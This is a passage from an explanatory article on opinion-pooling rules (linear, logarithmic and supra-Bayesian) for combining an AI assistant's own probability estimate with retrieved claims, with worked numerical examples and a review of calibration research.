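# How an AI assistant should combine its own estimate with retrieved claims: linear, logarithmic and supra-Bayesian pooling

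## What an assistant combines: its own estimate and retrieved claims

Opinion pooling combines several probability judgements about the same question into one. Statisticians and philosophers worked out its rules for groups of people, such as panels of climate experts. An AI assistant built on a large language model faces a version of the same problem. The model can often answer a question unaided, because training stores much factual information in its parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts). Many assistants also search the web, run tools or consult other AI agents before they reply. When the extra material comes from a document search, engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The assistant then has both its own estimate, which is the probability it gives to a claim before it sees any retrieved material on it, and retrieved testimony, which is what a page, tool,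 user or other agent asserts about the claim.

Neither the model's own estimate nor the retrieved claims are reliable enough to settle a question alone. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) repeats the usual argument for retrieval, that the information in a model's parameters is often incomplete, outdated or wrong. When Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, put factual questions to the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with no retrieved material, it answered 43.4% correctly and 44.6% wrongly. But retrieved pages can be wrong too. Pham and Tran describe how, in May 2024, a search engine recommended glue as an ingredient for pizza sauce and told people to eat a rock every day. Both answers faithfully followed the retrieved pages, one of which was a joke in a forum thread and the other a satirical article. Pham and Tran also cite a finding that 57% of web queries return paragraphs that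 contradict each other.

Researchers call a disagreement between retrieved text and the model's own answer a knowledge conflict, and much of their work is about which to follow. An assistant also has to decide how confident to be when the two agree. Suppose it estimates a probability of 0.70 that a certain railway bridge opened before 1900, and a retrieved page puts the probability at 0.80. Defensible rules for combining these estimates give answers from 0.75 to 0.90. Linear pooling, which averages the probabilities, gives 0.75 with equal weights, and logarithmic pooling, which here averages their log odds, gives almost the same. If the assistant and the page's author drew on entirely separate evidence and both started from even odds, the answer is 0.90, higher than either estimate. A supra-Bayesian agent, which treats other people's stated opinions as data, can reach any answer in that range,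 depending on how far it trusts the page and how much of the page's evidence it already had.

### Probability, odds and scores

The rules need only a small vocabulary.

- The probability of a claim is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly an agent expects the claim to be true. A probability of 0.70 means seven chances in ten.
- The odds are p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.70 corresponds to odds of 2.33, and 0.80 to odds of 4.
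- The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 at a probability of 0.50, 0.847 at 0.70, 1.386 at 0.80 and −0.847 at 0.30.
- The likelihood ratio of a report is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. A page with an 80% chance of affirming a true claim and a 20% chance of affirming a false one supplies a ratio of 4.
- Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before a report by the likelihood ratio to give the odds after it. Odds of 2.33 and a ratio of 4 make 9.33, a probability of 0.90.
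- Two reports are conditionally independent if, once the truth of the claim is fixed, one tells nothing further about the other. Two such reports with ratios of 4 have a joint ratio of 16; if the second is a copy of the first, the joint ratio stays at 4.
- An agent is calibrated if the claims to which it gives probability p turn out true a fraction p of the time. Of 100 claims at 0.70, about 70 should be true.
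- The Brier score is the squared distance between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false. An estimate of 0.70 costs 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false.
- The logarithmic score, written here as a cost, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what actually happened. An estimate of 0.70 costs 0.36 if the claim is true and 1.20 if it is false.

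On the log-odds scale, the multiplication in Bayes' rule becomes addition. Here, 0.847 plus 1.386 is about 2.23, which converts back to a probability of 0.90. Log-odds recur throughout the theory of pooling because independent pieces of evidence add on this scale.

Under both scores, an agent minimises its expected penalty by stating the probability it actually believes. An agent that believes a claim to degree 0.70 expects a Brier penalty of 0.21 if it states 0.70 and 0.25 if it states 0.90. The scores differ in how they penalise confident mistakes. An estimate of 0.99 for a false claim receives a penalty of 0.98 on the Brier score, which cannot exceed 1, but 4.61 on the logarithmic score, which has no upper limit. Calibration alone is a weaker standard than either score. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that a model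 which always states its overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated, even though that figure does not distinguish questions it answers reliably from those it guesses at. They add that calibration depends on the set of questions as well as the model, so good calibration on a benchmark does not guarantee good calibration on any one topic within it.

### Reading off the model's own estimate

Researchers have to infer a model's probability for a claim from its output, and the three common methods can give quite different numbers for the same question.

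The simplest way to get a model's own estimate is to ask it for a percentage. A second method uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. The researcher asks whether a proposed answer is true or false, then divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". A third method, sampling, is to ask the model the same question many times with some randomness switched on, group the replies that mean the same thing, and use the share that give an answer as the estimated probability of that answer. If 11 of 16 replies say a bridge was built before 1900, the estimated probability that it was is 0.69.

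Matta and colleagues tested all three methods on 1,500 short factual questions with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model. The calibration error, a typical gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.251 for sampling and 0.778 and 0.700 for the other two, which gave near-certain confidence whether or not the answer was right. But samples vary because tokens are chosen randomly, and treating that variation as uncertainty about the world assumes that the two match. In 31% of cases, the sampled confidence was higher for a two-step question than for its second step alone with the first step's answer supplied, which no single set of probabilities allows. Rewording a question changed the sampled confidence by 0.163 on average, enough to turn the assistant's own estimate of 0.70 into 0.54 or 0.86.

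Another weakness of token probabilities is that they depend on the surrounding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had already given and recomputed the average probability of each answer's tokens after different prompts. The mean was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The percentages that models state tend to be too high. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found them 25 to 60 percentage points above token probabilities on a hard multiple-choice exam.

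Stronger models' stated probabilities are better guides to their other behaviour. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each of nine models for 16 different responses per case, including bets, yes/no decisions and probabilities, on kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. They then inferred the single degree of belief that best explained the responses. In the best models, one stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive power of that inferred belief, but in weak models it recovered much less. This tests whether the stated figure predicts the model's other behaviour, not whether it is accurate, so it does not contradict the poor calibration that Matta and colleagues found. A capable model's stated percentage is therefore a reasonable reading of its own estimate, even when that estimate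 is wrong.

A single reading of a model's estimate is still noisy. Smolin and Wilder held the case fixed in two of the models and let the reasoning text vary, and about half of the variation in the stated probability came from which line of reasoning the model produced. Averaging several separate runs therefore gives a steadier estimate than a single reply. Access also limits the choice of method, because outside researchers can often see only a commercial model's replies. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses token probabilities for models that answer directly and stated probabilities for models that reason first.

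The method of eliciting the assistant's own estimate has to stay the same before and after retrieval. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) told models that a source had reported a coin's probability of heads, and varied the reported probability. Llama-3.1-8B's explicit estimate followed the report closely, but the probability it gave to heads as the next token changed by only 0.01 for each unit of change in the reported probability. A researcher who switched methods after the report would measure the effect of the switch along with the effect of the report.

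Timing matters for the same reason. An estimate that the model gives with the page in view is no longer its own. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) acknowledges that its procedure has this limit, because it asks for the model's prior answer while the retrieved passage is still visible. Pham and Tran tested Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on questions it had answered correctly with nothing to read. When they showed it a wrong context, it gave the right answer only 8.2% of the time, although their instructions allowed it to use its own knowledge. It is cleaner to ask the question first with no evidence in the prompt, as Kawada and Kellis (2026) do in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*.

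A probability also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Li and colleagues give the example of an observer who starts with no view about a coin. After either one head in two tosses or twenty heads in forty, the observer gives heads a probability of 0.50 on the next toss. One more head raises that probability to 0.60 in the first case but only to 0.51 in the second. Two assistants that both estimate 0.70 can therefore have good reason to respond differently to the same page.

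### Turning retrieved text into a number

Most retrieved pages make a flat statement ("the bridge opened in 1894") without giving a probability, so the assistant has to convert the statement into one before it can apply a pooling rule. Treating the statement as a probability of 1 would be a mistake. A linear pool with equal weights would then move the assistant's estimate from 0.70 to 0.85 whether the page was an engineering archive or a joke thread, and a logarithmic pool would move it to certainty, because a probability of 1 has infinite log-odds.

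It makes more sense to ask how probable the source's statement would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Kawada and Kellis do this for a source that proposes one answer out of several. Let r be the source's reliability, the probability that its answer is right. If the proposed answer is true, the source proposes it with probability r. If some other answer is true, that probability is (1 − r) multiplied by the share of the source's errors that fall on the proposed answer. A yes/no claim has only one wrong answer, so the likelihood ratio is r/(1 − r), or 4 for a source that is right 80% of the time. A page whose author began at even odds and arrived at 0.80 gives the same ratio, so the running example can represent either kind of testimony.

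When a question has more than two possible answers, the strength of a report as evidence depends on which errors the source tends to make, as well as how often it makes them. Kawada and Kellis use the sum 4 × 28 + 15, for which a faulty calculator returns 137 when the answer is 127. Suppose the calculator is right 80% of the time. If its errors are spread evenly over nine wrong answers, it is 36 times as likely to return 137 when the answer is 137 as when the answer is 127 (0.8 against 0.022). If half its errors on this sum come out as 137, the ratio drops to 8 (0.8 against 0.1), so the same report is much weaker evidence even though the calculator is equally accurate.

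An assistant also has to turn hedged statements into probabilities. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) has models report their confidence on a ten-point scale of phrases, where "Likely" covers 0.6 to 0.7 and "Almost certain" 0.9 to 1.0. An assistant could use such a scale in reverse to interpret the phrases on a page. However, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier work finding that models assign a higher number to the same phrase when it accompanies a statement they already believe. The assistant's own estimate then counts twice, once directly and once through its reading of "likely". To avoid this, the assistant can assign the phrase a number before looking at the claim.

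Even an explicit figure is hard to use without some idea of how reliable its source is. In the coin experiments, Li and colleagues presented the source's figure with its track record. Checkers had judged its past reports accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. A Bayesian should discount a figure of 0.80 much more heavily if it comes from the 55% source than from the 95% source.

### From expert panels to a single judge

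Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace linear pooling to the statistician Mervyn Stone in 1961, or even to Laplace. Stone considered a group that must make a joint decision and agrees on the value of each outcome but not on the probabilities. Statisticians soon turned to a single decision maker who consults experts, as in Winkler's *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions* (1968). In Morris's *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977), the decision maker also has an opinion. Morris proved that, for one calibrated expert and a continuous quantity, the decision maker should multiply the expert's assessment by his own prior. In the bridge example, the same multiplication gives 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 for true and 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 for false, which rescales to a probability of 0.90 for true. By 1995, when Jacobs reviewed the field in *Methods for Combining Experts'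 Probability Assessments*, the linear pool and the supra-Bayesian procedure were the two main classes of method.

Philosophers approached this question through disagreement between equals. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, retell David Christensen's case of two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads, where one gets $43 each and the other gets $45. Christensen holds that each friend should give the two answers equal credence, and Adam Elga defends equal weight as the general rule. Thomas Kelly at first argued that whoever reasoned correctly from the shared evidence may stand firm. He later argued that the right response depends on the total evidence, including any evidence of mistakes that the disagreement provides. The debate assumes that the two parties have the same evidence and equal ability, but a model and a web page rarely meet either condition. The page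 may report a document that the model never saw in training, and its author may be much more or much less careful than the model.

The assistant's position also differs from that of a panel. Dietrich and List distinguish procedural grounds for a pooling rule, on which the result should represent everyone's opinion fairly, from epistemic grounds, on which it should reflect the evidence and track the truth. A committee can care about both, but an assistant has no duty to represent web pages fairly and should compromise between opinions only when that gives the best estimate. Its position is closer to what Simon French called the expert problem, described in *Introduction and Overview of Structured Expert Judgement*, in which a decision maker outside the group asks experts for advice and remains responsible for what follows. The assistant differs from that decision maker in that one of the opinions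 it combines is its own. Its sources were also seldom written to answer its question, a difficulty that French (2012), in *Expert Judgment, Meta-analysis, and Participatory Risk Analysis*, treats separately as the textbook problem. The supra-Bayesian approach fits the assistant's position most directly because, as Pennock and Wellman (1999) note in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, it takes the perspective of a single agent. It is also the most demanding approach, since that agent must judge how probable every combination of the others' opinions would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

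## Linear pooling: averaging the probabilities

The linear pool is a weighted arithmetic average of probabilities. For an assistant with one source, the formula is

pooled probability = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × source's probability,

where the weight w is a number from 0 to 1. With equal weights, the running example works out as 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.75. An assistant that trusts itself more might set w to 0.8 and arrive at 0.72. One that trusts the page more might set w to 0.2 and arrive at 0.78. With several sources, each gets a weight and the weights add up to 1.

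An assistant that reads pages one at a time has to adjust the weights as it goes. Suppose its own estimate is 0.70, the first page gives the claim 0.80, and the second gives it 0.20. If the assistant takes a half-and-half average after each page, it moves to 0.75 and then to 0.475. If it reads the pages in the other order, it ends at 0.625, because the last page always counts for half. *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling* (Romeijn, 2020) gives a formula for splitting one pool into successive steps. To count all three opinions equally, the assistant gives the first page it reads a weight of one half and the next a weight of one third, which leads to 0.567 in either order.

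### What the weight means

A common interpretation of w is the chance that the assistant's own estimate is the one to trust. In *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, Gallow describes a version in which each party's weight is the prior probability that its judgement would be the more rational or more accurate one if the two disagreed. The average then follows from the ordinary rules of probability. Suppose the model and the page both repeat a figure from the same engineer's report, and one of them has miscopied it. If each is equally likely to have the correct figure, the claim is equally likely to deserve 0.70 or 0.80, so its overall probability is 0.75.

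This reading assumes that the other party's figure adds nothing once the assistant knows whom to trust. That is true if one figure was miscopied, but not if the model learned about the bridge from old timetables and the page's author consulted a parish record, because then both figures carry information.

Romeijn instead proposes that, under certain modelling assumptions, the weight on a source equals its truth-conduciveness. This is the probability that the source affirms a true claim minus the probability that it affirms a false one. A source that affirms 88% of true claims and 28% of false ones would get a weight of 0.60. Someone could therefore estimate the weight from the source's track record instead of choosing it by feel.

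### The axioms that single out averaging

Much of the theoretical case for the linear pool rests on two axioms. Eventwise independence requires the pooled probability of an event to depend only on the parties' probabilities for that event. Unanimity preservation requires the pooled probabilities to equal the parties' own when all the parties agree. Dietrich and List recount that Aczél and Wagner proved in 1980, and McConway in 1981, that linear pools are the only rules that satisfy both axioms when there are at least three possible answers. When there are only two, as with a single yes/no question, other rules also satisfy them.

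The proof uses the fact that probabilities add. Suppose the bridge opened before 1900, between 1900 and 1920, or later. The pooled probabilities of the first two periods must sum to the pooled probability that it opened by 1920. Under eventwise independence, each of these three pooled probabilities is a function of only the parties' probabilities for that event. By unanimity, if everyone gives an event zero, its pooled probability is zero. Setting the parties' probabilities for each of the first two periods to zero in turn then shows that all three functions are the same function, D, and that D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y), where x and y list the parties' probabilities for the two periods. The only functions that satisfy this equation and stay between 0 and 1 are weighted sums, and by unanimity the weights must total 1.

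A party must therefore have the same weight for every event, which is awkward because a source may be more reliable on some events than others. Suppose the model gives the three periods probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the page gives them 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. If the assistant gives the page a weight of 0.9 on the earliest period and 0.5 on the others, the results are 0.79, 0.15 and 0.10, which add up to 1.04 instead of 1.

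Eventwise independence lets an assistant pool one claim at a time, without working out what the source thinks about everything else. It also makes the result harder to manipulate by changing the list of questions. In Dietrich and List's example, adding hail to the list cannot change the pooled probability of snow, and McConway proved that eventwise independence is equivalent to this kind of stability. Unanimity preservation seems even harder to reject. If the model and the page both give 0.80, it seems the pooled probability should be 0.80 too.

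Eventwise independence is much less plausible for artificial combinations of events. Suppose two forecasters each give "snow or wind" a probability of 0.50, one because of evidence about snow and the other because of evidence about wind. A sensible pool would use their separate probabilities for snow and wind and give a result above 0.50, but eventwise independence forbids that. The classical theorem needs such combinations because it assumes that the parties assign a probability to every logical compound of the events. Five logically independent claims generate more than four billion compounds.

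Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, dropped the assumption that the list of questions is closed under "and" and "or". They proved that eventwise independence, with a suitable version of unanimity preservation, still forces linear pooling for many lists without this property. For a wider class of lists, the axioms only force the same formula for every event, and that formula need not be an average. This removes one objection to the axioms, because nobody has to pool opinions on "a blizzard or an interest-rate increase". It does not address whether the parties reached their probabilities from the same evidence, which is the question that matters most to an assistant.

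### Why agreement cannot raise confidence

A weighted average always lies between its smallest and largest inputs, so no choice of weights can take the pool of 0.70 and 0.80 above 0.80. If the two estimates rest on separate evidence and both started from even odds, the correct answer is 0.90. The gap grows with the number of sources. Suppose ten pages each give 0.80 based on separate observations. The equally weighted average of those ten estimates and the 0.70 is 0.79, while Bayes' rule gives odds of more than two million to one in favour of the claim.

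Averaging can even lower the assistant's probability when the evidence supports the claim. If the page gives 0.65 and its author began at even odds, the author's evidence favours the claim. Combining that evidence with the assistant's 0.70 should raise the probability to 0.81, but the equal-weight average lowers it to 0.675. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a similar case from David Christensen, in which a doctor who is 97% confident about a drug dosage learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident. Averaging lowers the doctor's confidence to 96.5%, but Christensen's intuition, which many share, is that the second opinion should raise it.

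These cases also count against unanimity preservation. Dietrich and List imagine a panel of climate experts who all give an event a probability of 0.9, each because private information raised it from a much lower starting point. Together they know more than any one of them, so the pooled probability should be higher than 0.9. With two such experts who both started from even odds, it should be about 0.99. If the experts had all read the same data and interpreted it in the same way, 0.9 would be right. The axiom is therefore reasonable only when the evidence is shared, and the assistant can't tell from the stated probabilities alone whether it is.

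### Pooling and then learning, or learning and then pooling

With fixed weights, the linear pool's result also depends on whether the assistant averages before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose the assistant's own estimate is 0.70, a page gives 0.20, and the assistant then finds a dated photograph that is four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The assistant can average the two probabilities and then apply Bayes' rule to the result, or update each probability on the photograph and then average.

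| Step | Own estimate | Page | Equal-weight pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the photograph | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.450 |
| Pool first, then update | | | 0.766 |
| Update each first, then pool | 0.903 | 0.500 | 0.702 |

Both procedures use the same opinions and the same photograph, but their results differ by more than six percentage points. Dietrich and List point out that this gives power to anyone who controls when information comes out. Statisticians call the missing property external Bayesianity, and the logarithmic pool has it. Albert Madansky proved in 1964 that a linear pool with fixed weights has it only if one party gets all the weight.

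The best reply is that the weights should change as evidence comes in. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two equally expert racegoers, Daniel and Fang, who learn that a horse won yesterday's race. Daniel had thought this very likely and Fang very unlikely, so Daniel now has the better track record and arguably deserves more weight. A theorem of Howard Raiffa's gives the exact adjustment, in which each party's new weight is proportional to its old weight times the probability it gave to the evidence.

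In the photograph example, suppose such a photograph would turn up with probability 0.8 if the claim were true and 0.2 if it were false. The photograph then had a probability of 0.62 under the assistant's own estimate and 0.32 under the page's figure. Starting from equal weights, the new weights are 0.66 and 0.34, and averaging 0.903 and 0.500 with these weights gives 0.766. The two procedures now agree. This fits the reading of w as the chance that one party is the one to trust, because a party that gave the photograph a higher probability has become more trustworthy. However, the assistant has to keep revising its weights, which removes much of the simplicity that made averaging attractive.

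The linear pool can also create a connection between events that every party considers unrelated. Elkin and Pettigrew give the example of Bill and Sue, who are about to toss a biased coin. Bill gives heads a probability of 0.25 and rain today 0.70, while Sue gives heads 0.60 and rain 0.40. Both think the coin has nothing to do with the weather.

- Averaging their opinions gives heads 0.425 and rain 0.55. If the two were unrelated, the probability of both would be the product, 0.234.
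- Bill's own probability for heads and rain together is 0.175 and Sue's is 0.24, so the linear pool gives 0.2075.
- After the coin lands heads, the pooled probability of rain is therefore 0.2075 / 0.425, or 0.49, when it had been 0.55.

If Bill and Sue price some bets by the pool and others as though the events were still unrelated, a bookmaker can exploit the difference. In Elkin and Pettigrew's version, the pair sell four bets for a total of $947.50, and exactly one of the bets must pay out $1,000.

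Heads lowers the probability of rain because Sue thought heads more likely than Bill did, so heads is evidence that she is the one to trust, and she also thought rain less likely. The drop to 0.49 is correct for someone who believes that either Bill or Sue is right but doesn't know which. It makes little sense if both have useful but incomplete information about the coin and the weather. Dietrich and List add that logarithmic and multiplicative pools do not always preserve judgements of independence either. They doubt that a pool should preserve such a judgement when it is accidental rather than based on insight into causes.

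### The equal weight view

In the debate about disagreement, philosophers call equals epistemic peers. Elga's equal weight view is that if someone thought beforehand that they and a friend were equally likely to judge a claim correctly, learning that they disagree should not change that. A linear pool with equal weights is a natural way to express this view in numbers. In the restaurant case, suppose each friend is 90% confident in their own answer ($43 or $45) and 5% confident in the other's. Averaging the probabilities gives each answer 47.5% and does not favor $44, which neither friend had any reason to believe.

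Christensen supports this with the principle that a person should assess whether they or their friend made the mistake without relying on the disputed reasoning. Otherwise anyone could dismiss a peer by repeating the calculation that the peer rejects.

In Jennifer Lackey's counterexample, a colleague denies in ordinary conversation that 2 + 2 = 4. It would be absurd to become less sure of the sum. It is more sensible to conclude that something is wrong with the colleague, who is not a peer on this question. An assistant is in the same situation when a page makes an obvious error. What a report says can be evidence of how reliable its source is, so a weight that the assistant fixes before reading the page will sometimes be wrong.

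### Averaging against Bayes' rule

Another line of criticism judges averaging by Bayes' rule. Steele (2012), in *Testimony as Evidence*, shows that a single average can always meet this standard, in the sense that some likelihood ratio produces the same result. Moving from 0.70 to 0.75 requires a ratio of 1.29. An assistant that gives equal weight to its own 0.70 and the page's 0.80 is therefore treating the page as quite weak evidence. If the page's estimate started at even odds and rested on separate evidence, the ratio would be 4.

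Richard Bradley objected in 2007 that averaging treats two experts who worked independently the same as two whose opinions are perfectly correlated, although a Bayesian would count the correlated pair only once. Steele defends averaging on the grounds that the axioms don't require the same weights for different groups of experts or different questions, so the weights can change with the pattern of dependence. But the weights then have to reflect competence, subject matter and shared sources, and the formula includes no method for turning these into a number.

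Linear averaging faces further difficulties when testimony about different questions arrives in instalments. Steele argues that the weights must then carry still more information if the order of the reports is not to matter, and ends by proposing a more limited role for such weights, which the standard form of linear averaging cannot fill. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, also find that order-independence favours another rule. If a reader starts at 0.40 and meets a columnist at 0.80, averaging gives 0.60, while the multiplicative rule they favour on these grounds gives about 0.73.

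Bradley later made a stronger objection, which Romeijn summarises: if an agent shares a starting probability with its experts and defers to them because they have learned more, linear pooling is possible only if the experts' opinions are equal. Suppose, as an extreme case, that one archivist has seen proof that the bridge opened in 1905, which rules out the claim, and so gives it a probability of 0. Another archivist, who has not seen the proof, gives 0.80. The right answer is 0, but the equal-weight average is 0.40. The agent gets 0 only by putting all the weight on the archivist with the proof. If the other archivist had found the proof instead, all the weight would have to go there, so the agent can't fix weights in advance that work in both cases.

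Gallow reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a common starting point. Suppose someone who has not yet heard the forecasts of two weather forecasters, Al and Bert, plans to adopt Al's probability of rain if they hear only Al's, Bert's if they hear only Bert's, and a weighted average if they hear both. Gallow proves that no coherent set of probabilities allows all three unless the person is certain that Al and Bert will agree.

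Suppose that each forecast must be either 1/3 or 2/3, and that the person weights Al and Bert equally. If Al says 1/3, the person will end at 1/3 if Bert agrees and at 1/2 if Bert says 2/3. Any chance that Bert will disagree therefore puts the person's probability of rain above 1/3 before Bert has spoken, which contradicts the plan to adopt Al's figure. Putting all the weight on Al would fix this, but the same reasoning applied to hearing Bert first would require putting all the weight on Bert.

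The general proof takes three steps. Write A and B for the two forecasts.

1. Anyone who adopts A alone but averages A and B together must expect B to equal A, on average, whatever A turns out to be. The same holds with A and B exchanged.
2. It follows that the expected value of A × B equals the expected value of A² and also that of B².
3. The expected value of (A − B)² is then zero, so A and B are certain to be equal.

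An assistant faces this conflict if its own estimates and a website's figures are each calibrated but sometimes differ. The conflict also explains why averages of calibrated forecasts tend to be miscalibrated. In *How to Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, Wroński and Gyenis (2024) extend the impossibility to a larger class of pooling rules. They also question Gallow's conditions, under which a person's ability to trust one expert depends on the other expert's features.

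Gallow suggests giving up full deference to each forecaster alone. One set of probabilities Gallow offers for the example makes equal-weight averaging coherent, but the person should then give rain a probability of 5/12 after hearing only Al's forecast of 1/3, and 7/12 after hearing only 2/3. Averaging therefore suits sources whose individual forecasts are too extreme. Alternatively, the person could rank the forecasters, so that Al's opinion overrides Bert's whenever both are known.

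### A procedural justification

Dietrich and List conclude in their review that linear pooling can be justified "procedurally" but not "epistemically". Averaging gives every member a say, but it does not reliably combine the evidence behind their views, even when more competent members get more weight.

Elkin and Pettigrew present a result of Pettigrew's that strengthens the procedural case. If a group adopts probabilities that are not a linear pool of its members' opinions, there is always some alternative that every member expects to be more accurate. Linear pools never have this defect, whichever standard accuracy measure the group uses. This gives a committee good reason to average, since its members have to stand behind the pooled probabilities. Elkin and Pettigrew note that this result matters much less to an individual revising their own opinion, because nobody else has to endorse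 the outcome. An assistant is also revising its own opinion, so the result gives it much less reason to average than it gives a committee.

Averaging does give an assistant one useful guarantee. Under the Brier score, an equal-weight average of differing estimates always has a lower penalty than choosing one of them at random would have on average. In the running example, the two estimates have an average penalty of 0.0650 if the claim is true and 0.5650 if it is false, while their average, 0.75, has penalties of 0.0625 and 0.5625. The penalty is 0.0025 lower either way, and the assistant doesn't need to know where the estimates came from. Elkin and Pettigrew show that, for estimates of numerical quantities in general, no other rule offers the same guarantee.

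Romeijn also argues that the impossibility results assume a common starting probability and full deference to every expert, which may be unrealistic. This has some force for web search, since few pages deserve full deference. But the argument only shows that averaging can be coherent, and the Brier guarantee only compares averaging with picking an estimate at random. If the model and the page have separate evidence and started from even odds, the correct probability is 0.90. The assistant's expected penalty is then 0.1125 if it states the average of 0.75 and 0.0900 if it states 0.90. The difference of 0.0225 is nine times the gain that averaging guarantees over picking at random.

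## Logarithmic and multiplicative pooling: combining the odds

Logarithmic and multiplicative pooling combine odds instead of probabilities. The logarithmic pool, also known as the geometric pool, is a weighted geometric average. When a question has several possible answers, the assistant calculates

(own estimate)^w × (source's probability)^(1 − w)

for each answer and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. For a yes/no claim, this reduces to a weighted average of log-odds:

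pooled log-odds = w × own log-odds + (1 − w) × source's log-odds.

In the running example with equal weights, the log odds of 0.847 and 1.386 average to 1.117, which converts back to a probability of 0.753. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.750, so the choice of pool hardly matters here, but it matters much more when one estimate is close to 0 or 1. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, give the example of one expert at 0.001 and another at 0.5. The logarithmic pool is about 0.03 and the linear pool about 0.25. They prefer the lower figure if the experts are calibrated, because a calibrated expert needs very strong evidence to go as low as 0.001, while 0.5 is no evidence either way.

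Their other example has three possible answers. One expert has nearly ruled out the first answer and the other has nearly ruled out the second. Each splits the remaining probability evenly between the other two answers, so both give the third just under 0.50. The linear pool leaves the third answer at 0.50, while the logarithmic pool raises it to 0.946, which makes sense if both experts had good reasons for nearly ruling out an answer. For a yes/no claim, though, both pools always lie between their inputs.

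The argument depends heavily on calibration. Suppose an overconfident model gives a claim a probability of 0.99 when its evidence only justifies 0.70, and a retrieved page gives it 0.30. The logarithmic pool is 0.87 with the model's stated estimate and 0.50 with the justified one. The same correction moves the linear pool less, from 0.65 to 0.50. Since models often state percentages that are too high, an assistant should correct its own estimate before it averages log-odds.

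### Why the order of pooling and updating doesn't matter

The main theoretical argument for the logarithmic pool is that it is externally Bayesian, meaning the result is the same whether the parties update on new evidence before or after pooling. The linear pool with fixed weights lacks this property, as the earlier example showed with an assistant's estimate of 0.70, a page at 0.20 and a photograph with a likelihood ratio of 4.

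| Step | Own estimate | Page | Equal-weight logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the photograph | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.433 |
| Pool first, then update | | | 0.753 |
| Update each first, then pool | 0.903 | 0.500 | 0.753 |

(This matches the 0.753 of the running example only by coincidence.) The photograph multiplies each party's odds by 4, and the pool raises these factors to the powers w and 1 − w. The photograph therefore multiplies the pooled odds by 4^w × 4^(1 − w), which is 4 because the weights sum to 1, so it counts exactly once. If the weights summed to 2, it would count twice and multiply the pooled odds by 16.

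Christian Genest proved in 1984 that logarithmic pools are externally Bayesian and preserve unanimity, but other rules also have both properties. Dietrich and List explain that Genest, McConway and Schervish described the whole class of such rules in 1986, and that it includes pools whose weights vary with the parties' opinions, provided the weights stay the same when everyone updates on the same evidence. Further axioms single out the ordinary logarithmic pool, but Dietrich and List consider them technical and not compelling in their own right. Huang (2025) therefore goes too far in *LLM-Prior* by calling the logarithmic pool the only externally Bayesian rule.

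Huang uses the rule to merge probability distributions that language models write for several agents, each working from its own local documents. This use is doubtful because the agents have read different documents, and a rule that preserves unanimity gives no extra weight to their agreement.

### The closest distribution to the inputs

The logarithmic pool can also be seen as a compromise, because for given weights it is the distribution with the smallest weighted average Kullback–Leibler divergence to the inputs. The divergence from one distribution to another is the extra logarithmic penalty an agent should expect if it states the second when the first is correct. The linear pool minimises the weighted average divergence in the other direction, from the inputs to the pool. That average is the expected extra penalty if one of the inputs is correct and the weights are their chances of being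 the correct one.

Neyman and Roughgarden describe how the logarithmic pool gives the largest guaranteed improvement over trusting one expert at random under the logarithmic score. In the running example, choosing one of the estimates at random gives an average penalty of 0.2899 if the claim is true and 1.4067 if it is false. Stating the pooled estimate of 0.753 lowers the penalty by 0.0067 in both cases. This guarantee is the counterpart of the linear pool's guarantee under the Brier score, and it too only compares pooling with a random choice.

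Minimising divergence does not settle what the weights should be either. De Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2018), in *Choosing the weights for the logarithmic pooling of probability distributions*, chose weights for four experts by minimising the total divergence between their opinions and the pool. The procedure gave one expert 96% of the weight and two experts none, and the resulting pool predicted the observed data less well than an equal-weight pool.

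### Zeros and the division of answers

If either party gives an answer a probability of zero, the logarithmic pool is also zero for that answer, as long as that party has any weight. This is correct for the two archivists, because one of them had seen proof against the claim, yet the linear pool was 0.40. But a zero caused by a misprint on a page rules out an answer just as completely as a zero based on proof. If every answer gets a zero from at least one party, there is nothing left to rescale and the pool is undefined. Dietrich and List avoid this by requiring every party to give every answer a probability above zero.

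Very small probabilities cause a milder form of the same problem. If the assistant's own estimate is 0.70 and a carelessly written page gives the claim a probability of one in a million, the equal-weight logarithmic pool is about 0.0015. The assistant can reduce this effect by allowing for the page's reliability. A flat denial from a source that is right 80% of the time then counts as 0.20, and the pool is 0.433.

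The result also depends on how the assistant divides up the possible answers. Suppose it divides the bridge's possible opening dates into before 1900, 1900 to 1920, and after 1920. The assistant gives these periods probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the page gives them 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7.

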